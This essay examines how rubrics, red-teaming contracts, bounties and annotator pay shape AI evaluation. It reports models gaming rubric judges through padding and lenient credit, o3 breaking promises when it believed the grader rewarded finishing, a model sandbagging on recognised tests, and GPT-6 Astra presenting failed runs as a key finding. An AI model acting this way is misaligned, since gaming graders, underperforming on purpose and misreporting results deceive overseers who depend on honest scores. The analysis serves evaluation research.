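Answer B wins because its two useful additions slightly outweigh its one falsehood. The rubric's author can reverse this result by raising the last weight above 1.0, if she thinks to do so. The judge can decide the first four criteria by reading the answer, but the last requires knowledge of the drug. If the judge misses the error, answer B gets a perfect score.

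### The case that rubrics widen what buyers measure

An annotator who gives an answer an overall mark may never think about pharmacists or double doses. A rubric that lists both prompts the annotator to check them every time, and a specialist can write it once for many judges who know less than she does.

Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training a small model on health questions and evaluating it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one comparison, a model trained on a judge's overall marks scored 23.9%, while one trained with the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Training with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers worked about as well, at 35.9%, but rubrics it wrote without reference answers led to a score of only 32.0%.

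Much of the improvement came from the reference answers. A model trained on single overall marks from a judge given a reference answer but no rubric scored 31.7%. For a buyer with limited expert hours, having specialists write good answers and letting a model derive the criteria may therefore work about as well as having specialists write the rubrics.

The wording of the criteria also matters. *KWBench* (2026), a test of office work, includes a guide that tells rubric writers to check whether an answer explains why something is true instead of merely stating it, and whether it proposes a way to deal with a risk instead of merely predicting one. Under the guide, at least 40% of the criteria should concern solutions.

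Rubric criteria can recover some of the help that matters later. An experienced programmer who knows that duplicated rules cause trouble later can write "defines each tax rule in only one place", and a teacher can write "asks the student to try the next step before showing it". A judge can then check a response now for features that the expert expects to matter later. These criteria recover only the consequences that experts already know how to predict, and someone still has to find out whether students taught this way learn more.

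### The case that rubrics narrow work to what people can list

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model is trained hard against rubrics. Most of them, like Gunjal and colleagues, work at the data vendor Scale AI. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weaker or a stronger judge. Three leading models then checked the judges' decisions.

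The weaker judge often gave credit for criteria that the model's answers hadn't met. On medical questions, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. For the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely addressed the right general topic. With the weaker judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, even as the training reward kept rising.

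These results cast some doubt on the earlier ones because the cheap judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used both to train their models and to score the HealthBench answers. Some of their gains may reflect lenient scoring. They also found a smaller gain on a multiple-choice science test, which leaves much less room for leniency.

Training with a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their three checkers to compare the resulting medical model with the original. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

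| Quality, marked from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' contents explain the difference. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Listing five facts an answer should mention is easy, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

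This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's prediction that optimising a partial score reduces whatever the score omits, but it doesn't prove that the rubrics' imbalance was the cause, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics. Their checkers were language models, which may miss the same things or be biased against long answers. A language model also generated the training rubrics, and paid experts might have written better ones. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were less lopsided, though they still gave 76% of their weight to including things.

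Rubric writers may face pressure to produce the same imbalance. Gunjal and colleagues recommend writing each criterion so that a judge can apply it without outside context or specialist knowledge. This makes judging more reliable, but it favours "states the usual starting dose" over "recommends a dose that suits this patient". A reviewer can also approve the first kind faster, so if vendors pay for accepted rubrics, annotators have good reason to write more of that kind. No study appears to have tested this by varying rubric writers' pay.

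*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, padding and praising one's own answer among the other known ways models win a judge's approval. To catch such problems, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family re-mark answers every 20 training steps and tracks how many criteria only the training judge marks as met. This would show when the training judge is being fooled, but not when the rubric is missing a criterion, because both judges use the same rubric.

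### High scores and work that nobody would accept

Companies also use rubrics and automatically checkable tasks to test finished models, and the same gaps can make a model look more useful than it is. The research group Epoch AI looked for this by having models do its own work and holding them to the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports results for six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

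*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two best models both averaged 65%, even though Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their response length too low, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Astra would have received full marks under a rubric that required only a key finding with supporting figures.

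Epoch's graders also used rubrics, so the format alone doesn't explain the gap. Epoch's rubrics came from people who do the work, and Epoch counted any score below 100% as a failure. An average score can hide a fatal flaw if the answer succeeds on several easy items, as happened with answer B.

The Remote Labor Index avoids averages by having human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept a finished freelance project. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional's work on 15.8% of projects. The best system at the index's launch reached 2.5%, so models are improving quickly even by this standard.

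Epoch's researchers offer several reasons why benchmarks overstate models' abilities. Many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models specifically to score well on them. The researchers don't attribute the overstatement to annotators' pay, and their results can't show whether pay contributed.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model trained on an incomplete score might neglect whatever the score leaves out. It might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when it knows its developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested OpenAI's o3 for this second behavior. They used versions saved early and late in a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training.

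Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers had to create a conflict. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task where it could keep an explicit promise or break it to finish the job.

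| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mainly when it thought honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, while its preferences among the other parties changed much less.

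The tests covered only coding, and the trend was stronger in some than in others. Teaching a model false beliefs may also have side effects. Højmark and colleagues attribute the change to reinforcement learning and don't examine annotators or their pay.

The result makes it harder for a buyer to tell whether a new criterion has worked. Suppose a model's tutoring answers do too much of the student's work, and the buyer adds a criterion that rewards hints. The model may learn to teach better, or it may learn only that this grader rewards hints. Its scores would rise either way. The difference might show only where the model predicts that no grader will look, which could include most of what happens to the student after the conversation ends.

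## What red-teaming contracts pay for and what they miss

Red-teamers look for bad behavior that ordinary grading misses, so a buyer may depend on them to catch a model that behaves well only when there are signs that it will be graded. But when a red-teamer finds nothing, the buyer can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the red-teamer hardly tried, so contracts tend to pay for things the buyer can see, such as hours, finished conversations or proven failures.

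### What each kind of contract rewards

Suppose a buyer pays R dollars for each failure a reviewer accepts. If a search takes h hours and has a probability p of producing one, the red-teamer's average hourly income is

p·R / h

Unless the buyer ties payment to harm, red-teamers earn no more for finding a failure that could do more harm. Suppose each accepted failure pays $10. A small variation on a known failure might take five minutes and win acceptance half the time, which averages $60 an hour. A search for a new kind of failure might take five hours and succeed one time in twenty, which averages 10 cents an hour.

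The same reasoning gives predictions for other contracts.

| Contract | What earns money | Who decides | Worth repeating | Worth avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Time on the task | The buyer, from time records | Comfortable topics that fill the hours | Anything that might cost future work |
| Pay per accepted failure | Each failure that passes review | A reviewer | Variations on a failure that passed | Long searches, and failures that are hard to prove |
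| Prize competition | A high score or rank | Judges or software | Whatever the scoring counts | Work that won't be ready by the deadline |
| Bounty | A report that meets the published terms, sometimes only the first | The company | Reports that take little time to write | Flaws outside the terms, or that someone has probably reported |

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers. It lists 12 that offered people money and two that relied on other rewards, but does not test what difference the rewards made.

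### Anthropic's crowd workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which Anthropic used two of these pay schemes. It paid 307 workers on Mechanical Turk between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations in which they tried to make a model say something harmful. Another 17 workers, from the freelance site Upwork, earned $20 an hour. Workers rated their own success, but Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk group for finishing conversations, so that group earned more per hour by working fast.

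Some red-teamers reused a single sentence across attacks, changing a word or two each time. Ganguli and colleagues blame the pay, which encouraged them to complete as many tasks as possible. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each. That concentration alone doesn't show that they were chasing money, since red-teamers generally said they enjoyed the work.

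When reviewers sorted 1,000 of the attacks by topic, the five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying. Most of these are easy to recognise. The researchers saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's staff informally found other kinds of failure missing from the data. The instructions may explain these gaps as well as the pay does, because they suggested some topics but did not mention code.

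Workers had little reason to look for deception that develops slowly. The instructions asked for four exchanges per conversation, and most conversations had between one and four. A worker would have earned no more for drawing out a subtle lie over twenty exchanges than for getting an insult in the first exchange.

Paying only for successful attacks would have made a worker's income depend heavily on who reviewed the attacks, because reviewers' agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The safest strategy for workers would have been to submit only attacks that produced blatant failures.

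### Twenty-one targets at DEF CON

The organisers of a 2023 contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, defined in advance the failures that contestants would try to cause. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes to attempt any of 21 challenges, and seven judges scored the results. One challenge, worth 20 points according to Michigan Public (2023), was to make a model produce false claims about a political figure or event from history. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

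The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show how often the 2,244 participants tried each challenge. The table gives the two most popular and the two least popular.

| What the model had to do | Conversations | What a judge had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | Compare it with the real number |
| Get some mathematics wrong | 1,668 | Redo the calculation |
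| Give false information about US citizens' rights | 275 | Look it up |
| Treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 | Compare the answers about each group |

The first two account for 23% of all conversations. This fits a drift toward failures that are easy to prove, but the counts include failed attempts. People may have needed more tries to get the card number, or found it more fun. Judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, about 42% (the slides give 45.39%). ITPro Today reports that contestants found it easy to make the chatbots say false things but rather hard to make them break their own rules. Anyone short of time therefore had good reason to try for false statements.

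In five challenges, judges accepted only falsehoods they could verify on Wikipedia. The rule made judging quicker, but it excluded errors on subjects that Wikipedia covers badly, where users may be least able to notice them. Harms that develop slowly could not emerge in a 50-minute session. Contestants could score for some kinds of dishonesty, such as a model claiming to be human or contradicting itself, but no challenge covered deception sustained over a long conversation.

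The organisers changed the task in 2024. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, the new event was meant to resemble a realistic evaluation. Instead of looking for one-off prompts, participants had to back up their reports with statistics, which made each report better evidence of a pattern. One participant wrote for AI Village, the group behind the event, that he couldn't finish his fourth report because he had no time left to count his prompts. He still won a grand prize for the number of reports he had submitted, while another grand prize went to the best single report.

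### Competitions and bounties in 2025 and 2026

Quantity mattered even more in a contest that the company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the contest offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attempts, speed and being first. Software first judged whether attempts succeeded, and government experts heard appeals. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

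Under these ter, contestants had reason to try an entry that worked once on other behaviors and models. The researchers found groups of nearly identical entries that had each worked on at least five kinds of bad behavior and two models. The repetition had some value because it showed that models from different companies shared weaknesses, but later copies presumably added little. For their benchmark, the researchers kept 4,700 entries, with at most five for each combination of behavior and model. We can't tell from that limit how many of the other entries were duplicates, and nobody seems to have published a duplication rate for this contest, the DEF CON one or Anthropic's exercise.

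In August 2025, OpenAI ran a competition with very different terms, offering ten $50,000 prizes for unreported flaws in its model gpt-oss-20b. Each team could submit only five findings, so volume brought no advantage. The rules in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) required judges to score each finding from 0 to 10 for severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and insight into method. Suggested topics included deception, hidden motives and sandbagging (concealing abilities during a test).

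Work on deception could therefore earn a prize, and ndurner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* reports an honourable mention for studying how the model sandbags when it recognises a test. Harms that take months to appear were a poor fit, because teams had three weeks and needed results that others could reproduce. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) counts more than 600 competitors in the final ranking, so at most about one in 60 won money. People who rely on red-teaming for a living could hardly accept such terms as regular work.

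Bounties usually stay open longer, but their terms can exclude slow harms just as firmly. The safety bounty OpenAI (2026) announced in March covers, among other things, harmful actions by AI agents. For attacks in which an outsider takes control of a user's agent, the behavior must recur at least 50% of the time. A failure in one conversation out of a hundred would not qualify, although a product with many users could produce it thousands of times a day. Flaws outside the listed categories may earn a reward if they offer a direct path to harm and the company can take "discrete" steps to fix them. A report that ChatGPT gradually makes students dependent on it would probably meet neither condition.

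Some bounties also reserve the top prize for whoever succeeds first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first complete success and smaller, discretionary awards for partial ones. A participant who suspects that someone else is close to winning has good reason to stop.

Software companies that pay for reports of security flaws now have another problem, because a chatbot can write a plausible report in seconds and an engineer may need hours to check it. Google froze one of its programmes amid a flood of badly researched reports (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). GitHub responded to a similar flood by splitting its bounty into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). OpenAI raised its maximum payment for exceptional security findings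 to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Larger rewards encourage serious research, but they also give people more reason to submit guesses.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Writing questions that models get wrong is also a form of red-teaming, and it shows what can happen when a buyer checks that models fail a question more carefully than it checks the answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions assembled for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The organisers offered prizes for questions that had a definite answer and that leading models failed.

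A computer can check both conditions by comparing the models' answers with the author's, but it takes an expert to judge whether the author's answer is right. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

Selecting questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong official answers. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions are faulty in this way. Models get 80% of the sound questions right, but give the official wrong answer to only 5% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 questions, they are marked wrong on 190 sound ones and about 48 faulty ones, so 20% of the selected questions are faulty. If the models improve to 95% on the sound questions, they miss only about 48 of those, and half of the selected questions are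 faulty. Buyers therefore have to check apparent failures more carefully as models improve.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions using human experts and its own AI tools. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models couldn't answer, and it released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. The organisers reviewed a health-focused subset and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% when counted in a way closer to FutureHouse's.

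Physics questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one reasonable answer. For example, the official answer to a question about metal fatigue was based on 10 million cycles of stress, though 1 million is an equally standard choice.

A question can also stump models without testing much. Metacelsus, in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, complains of "gotchas" and cites one about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of it. These complaints and audits show what got through the exam's checks, but not how much the prizes contributed, because nobody collected a comparable set of questions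 without offering prizes.

### Paying for novelty, coverage and searches that find nothing

A buyer who wants new kinds of failure can pay more for them, but the price depends on what else the contract rewards. In the invented example at the start of this section, a new kind of failure takes 100 hours of searching on average. If variations earn $60 an hour, the buyer has to offer $6,000 to make the search equally attractive. If the buyer stops paying for variations and the red-teamer could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, $2,000 is enough, plus something for the risk. Refusing to pay for variations may therefore encourage the search more than a large bonus would.

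OpenAI's 2025 competition came closest to this, giving 0 for a straight duplicate, 1 for a simple variation and 5 for a substantially new pathway. But if judges added the five scores, a duplicate with full marks for everything else would get 40 points, while a completely new discovery with 10 for novelty and 7 on each of the other four criteria would get 38. A buyer who cares most about novelty could make it a condition of payment instead of one score among five.

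Red-teamers also need to know what counts as new. If the company's list of known flaws is secret, someone may work for weeks on a flaw and earn nothing because another person reported it the day before. A failure can also be new without being important, as the oganesson question shows.

Assigning red-teamers specific areas to cover directly addresses their tendency to avoid some topics. Feffer and colleagues tested how much such assignments matter by having one model attack five models, including a copy of itself, under 45 sets of instructions. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by about 24% on average, compared with 31% for changing the model under attack. They conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't be used to certify the absence of harms its instructions didn't cover.

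But attackers given narrow assignments found fewer failures in two of the three areas. When the instructions asked broadly about harms to people's autonomy, 19.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 15.3% when the instructions named one specific harm. The attackers in this study were unpaid models, so human red-teamers might react differently. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of harms with open exploration, partly because many attacks in their data fit none of their 19 named categories. A contract could do this by assigning most of the hours to listed harms and leaving the rest for open exploration.

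Assigning work also makes failed searches informative. *IH-Challenge* (2026) had 127 remote workers each attack ten assigned combinations of system and task, and recorded their attempts as well as their successes.

| System under attack | Success rate | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R, the version under evaluation | 11.7% | 52 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with a monitor on its output | 7.1% | 43 |

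Without the last column, a buyer couldn't tell a safer model from a less persistent team. If the contract had paid only for successes, workers would have earned nothing for most of their work on the two safer systems and would have had little reason to continue past the first few attempts.

A buyer who pays for unsuccessful searches needs to know what those searches show about the model. If a model fails on a fraction f of one kind of input, the chance of no failures in n random tries is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% when f is above about 3/n, so 300 random tries without a failure suggest a failure rate under 1%. This estimate applies only to inputs like the ones the red-teamer tried, and a real attacker won't choose inputs at random. The record therefore has to include which inputs she tried as well as how many.

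Duplicate reports, which earn nothing in most bounties, can help the buyer estimate how many failures remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams search the same area independently. One finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it probably found about half of all the failures. That puts the total near 30, of which the two teams have found 25. If only two failures had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 150. Both estimates are probably too low, because the easiest failures are the most likely to appear on both lists.

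The method works only if each team gets paid even for failures the other has already found. Both teams must also search honestly, and paying them for their time tempts them to log attempts without much thought. A buyer can test for that by hiding a known flaw in the assigned area and seeing whether the team finds it. No published experiment appears to have compared paying red-teamers per failure with paying them for novelty or for documented searches that found nothing.

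## How to check work whose right answer is costly to know

A known flaw that a buyer hides for a red-teamer to find is a kind of gold question. Buyers mix gold questions into every sort of annotation because grading the answers takes almost no effort. Writing the questions is harder, because a buyer who wants to test whether annotators look up the facts has to look them up first. Shortcuts produce questions that a hurried annotator gets right without looking anything up.

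### Gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two requirements for gold questions in preference labelling. The answer should be certain, because an annotator who disagrees with the gold answer on a close call, such as the paper's example of two similar essays on the history of the bed, may only have different taste. The question should also look like ordinary work, or annotators will take care only on the test questions.

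Their method finds such items without an expert. A reward model estimates how likely people are to prefer each answer in a pair, and the buyer keeps the pairs where the model's confidence is highest. In the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence, the model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried.

Liu and colleagues then recruited 90 annotators on Prolific, a site where researchers hire people for studies. Each annotator chose the safer of two answers nine times, for £1 plus a £0.50 bonus for getting both gold questions right. Half saw gold questions that the reward model had picked. The others saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys.

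| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven items, for annotators who got both gold questions right | For annotators who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Same pairs, with an instruction added | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The uninstructed questions separated good annotators from poor ones by 11 points, compared with 7 for the attention checks. With only 45 people in each group, the difference between those gaps may be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it. Two questions are a weak test, since someone who clicks at random gets both right a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, partly because annotators can defeat a small set.

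Picking items for their certainty probably also limits the check to the easiest part of the work, though the experiment didn't test this. The reward model gave the right answer a probability above 99.99% in the gold pairs, and another model gave it a probability above 90% in the ordinary ones. In one gold pair, a user asks how to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention. An annotator can tell without looking anything up that the answer suggesting licensed contractors is less safe than the one that says to leave the animals alone and protect their habitats.

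A pair whose ranking depends on the right dose of lisinopril would seldom pass this selection unless something visible also indicated the better answer. Reward models also learn annotators' habits, such as the dislike of hedging, so a model may score a pair with high confidence merely because one answer hedges. An annotator who never checks a fact could get every question like these right.

A buyer can also pay for research to establish the right answer. For example, a pharmacist can determine the right dose, and the buyer can then write a pair of answers in which the wrong one is longer, tidier and more confident, so that annotators can't pick out the right one at a glance. If the pharmacist's hour costs $120 and 300 annotators see the question, it costs 40 cents per annotator, though the question may stop being a reliable check once annotators start sharing answers.

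Gold questions can also contain accidental clues. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a position skew of 0.916 in their pairs of good and bad designs. With a skew that large, a judge could do well by always choosing the same side. The researchers removed the skew by randomising the sides.

### Expert reviewers and repeated items

Spot checks use real work, so nobody has to write a question. The usual measure is how often the annotator and the reviewer agree. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by most of the same researchers, shows why that can say little about effort. If an annotator is careful on a share η of items and guesses on the rest,

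P(annotator and expert agree) = (1 + c·η) / 2

where c measures how clear the items are and how far the expert shares the annotator's preferences. Suppose 95% of careful people, experts included, would choose the same answer. Then c is 0.81, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time. If only 70% would choose it, c is 0.16 and the careful annotator agrees just 58% of the time. Someone tossing a coin manages 50% in both cases, so on close calls the expert needs a very large sample to tell the two annotators apart.

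The paper uses four real preference datasets to estimate how many items a reviewer would need to check. On three of them, even an ideal reviewer would need roughly 100 to 500 items per annotator to tell whether the annotator was taking full care. On the fourth, where most pairs have a clear winner, far fewer would be enough. An annotator may produce 1,000 labels a week, so a weekly assessment could mean reviewing several hundred of them. A buyer who could afford that much expert review could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then need someone to check their work.

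Those figures are for matters of preference. Two pharmacists who look up the same dose will nearly always agree, so a few dozen checks can reveal a lot about an annotator's accuracy. The obstacle is the cost of each check. Having the reviewer skim saves money, but the check then measures whether the annotator and the reviewer have the same first impression.

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes a cheaper method, self-consistency monitoring, in which annotators unknowingly label some items twice. The buyer counts how often the two labels match:

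P(same label twice) = (1 + (1 − δ)·η) / 2

δ allows for honest changes of mind. If δ is 0.02, a fully careful annotator repeats a label 99% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items repeats it 89%. The repeat rate doesn't depend on other people's taste. According to the paper's calculations, repeated items usually identify careless annotators with fewer checks than expert review does, especially when most items are close calls.

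The advantage, though, exists only if careless annotators choose at random. One who always chooses the longer answer will label a repeated item the same way both times and score 100%, slightly better than the careful annotator. An annotator who looks up a dose only the second time, and corrects the label, loses a point. Repeated items should therefore catch random clicking and fatigue, but they are nearly useless against drift toward format or tone, because that drift is a consistent habit.

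### A pass mark or a sliding scale

A buyer can attach a bonus to any of these checks in two simple ways. A binary contract pays the whole bonus to annotators who reach a pass mark and nothing to the rest. A linear contract pays each annotator in proportion to the share of their checked items that pass.

*How Humans Help LLMs* compares both with an ideal contract, written by a buyer who can see exactly how careful the annotator is. With n checked items, the buyer's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to

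1 / √(n·log n) for a binary contract, and 1 / n for a linear one.

Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the linear contract's shortfall to 25% of its original size, but the binary contract's only to about 44%. No contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one, though some may do better by a constant factor. Better checks also shrink the shortfall, and more so for the linear contract.

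Pass marks do worse because annotators respond to them. If more checks made a careful annotator almost certain to pass, he could ease off a little and still be fairly sure of the bonus. Liu and colleagues show that with a fixed pass mark, the annotator's chosen effort moves closer to the mark as checks accumulate, so the buyer has to keep moving the mark. A linear contract has no pass mark for annotators to aim just above.

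These results are theorems, and nobody has compared the two contracts on working annotators. The theorems assume that annotators dislike risk. If annotators don't mind risk and the buyer can pay or fine them any amount, the number of checks makes no difference. The theorems also treat quality as a single thing, so they don't cover cases where the checks measure format better than truth. In those cases, a linear bonus on a format score would presumably be a more efficient way to get annotators to do the wrong work.

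### Paying annotators to agree

When nobody knows the right answer, a buyer can still compare annotators with one another. One method, peer prediction, bases each annotator's pay on how their reports relate to other annotators' reports. In the simplest version, two annotators earn money whenever they give the same label. If everyone else is careful, the best way to match them is to be careful too.

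Annotators could also all match by always choosing the first answer. Later schemes prevent this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, which they estimate from labels on different items. The invented example below assumes that the true answer and the longer answer each come first half the time.

| What both annotators do | How often they agree | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Check the facts, and get 80% of items right | 68% | 18 points |
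| Always choose the first answer | 100% | 0 points |
| Always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50 points |

The correction removes any reward for always choosing the first answer. But annotators who choose by length still earn almost three times as much as those who check the facts, and they finish sooner.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that no scheme can rule this out if it uses only annotators' reports and doesn't need to know in advance how those reports should be distributed. Suppose such a scheme can get annotators to report either of two signals honestly, and that reporting signal X pays everyone at least as well as reporting signal Y. Now imagine a job where X is which answer is longer and Y is which answer is true. The buyer receives a list of choices and can't tell which signal they are based on, so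 annotators earn at least as much by reporting length, and they avoid the effort of checking.

According to the theorem, every such scheme has some situation where the shortcut pays better, but this doesn't mean that annotators will find it. In the experiments Gao and colleagues cite, people mostly reported honestly, but in one experiment they settled on reports that carried no information.

Spot checks favor annotators who judge by truth over those who judge by length, because a trusted reviewer's verdict depends on truth. Gao and colleagues ask whether adding peer prediction helps. They compare two contracts that reward agreement with the reviewer on a random sample of items. For all other items, one contract pays for agreement with peers and the other pays a fixed sum. For all the peer-prediction schemes they examined, under mild conditions, the fixed-sum contract needs no more checking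 than the peer contract and usually gives a stronger guarantee. An annotator who starts checking facts while everyone else goes by length stops matching them, so under the peer contract, the rewards from spot checks have to make up for her lost agreement pay as well as her effort.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spot Check Equivalence* that this conclusion depends on narrow assumptions. Gao and colleagues fix the bonus for a checked item, although a buyer could raise the bonus and check less. They also add up pay item by item, while a tournament, which pays annotators by rank, often gets the same effort for less money. Finally, they assume that everyone who skips the work sees exactly the same low-effort signal.

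Xu and colleagues simulated 50 annotators working on 500 items, with five labels per item. Annotators who made less effort gave more random answers. At a moderately high level of effort, ranking annotators by simple agreement motivated them better than ranking them on a 60% sample with known answers. At low effort it did much worse, because annotators gain little by matching random answers.

So the disagreement is largely about what careless annotators do. Paying for agreement exposes annotators who click at random but rewards those who all go by the same visible feature. Xu and colleagues concede that chatbot labels are at risk of being made by such a feature, because it is much easier to tell whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers missed more errors in assertive texts, which suggests that at least some annotators do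 use that shortcut.

Xu and colleagues described a proposed fix that also pays better-informed annotators for predicting what hurried ones will say, on the theory that anyone who has done the work knows what a quick look would suggest. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan outlined a payment rule designed for preference labels, but they had not yet proved that it gives the guarantees they want.

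Paying for agreement can distort reports even when annotators look at the right thing. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, consider raters who form a fine-grained opinion but can report only "high" or "low". Suppose average quality is 0 and the buyer asks for "high" above 0.1. A rater who puts an item at 0.11 should say "high", but expects only 48% of other raters to do so, and so says "low". Once raters near the threshold do this, the effective threshold rises to, say, 0.13, which gives the raters just above it the same reason to switch, and this continues until everyone says "low" for every item.

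Correcting for chance agreement usually stops this slide, but it often leaves only one stable cutoff between the two categories, and that may not be the cutoff the buyer wants. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking annotators for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, and converting it to two categories afterwards. A buyer can do this without changing what annotators have to look up.

### Throwing away disagreement

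Buyers who discard items on which annotators disagree assume much the same thing as buyers who pay for agreement, that annotators who agree are probably right. NVIDIA drops pairs whose scores are too far apart, and Wu and colleagues require at least 60% agreement among their experts. Both filters remove noise if errors are random, but they can miss errors that annotators share because they took the same shortcut.

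Suppose three annotators compare two answers about a drug, and the false one sounds better. Each annotator has a one-in-five chance of looking up the dose and choosing the true answer. Otherwise, the annotator chooses the false answer because it sounds better.

| Annotators who look up the dose | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | All choose the false answer |
| One | 38.4% | Two choose the false answer |
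| Two | 9.6% | Two choose the true answer |
| Three | 0.8% | All choose the true answer |

When the false answer in a pair sounds better than the true one, 80% of individual labels are wrong before filtering. If the buyer keeps only unanimous pairs, 98.5% of the surviving labels on these misleading pairs are wrong. Pairs in which the true answer also sounds better all survive, since everyone labels them correctly, so misleading pairs make up a smaller share of the dataset than they did before filtering.

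If annotators earn nothing for discarded items, the filter also determines their pay. On a misleading pair, an annotator who judges by how the answers sound gets paid 64% of the time. One who looks up the dose gets paid only if both colleagues also looked it up, which happens 4% of the time.

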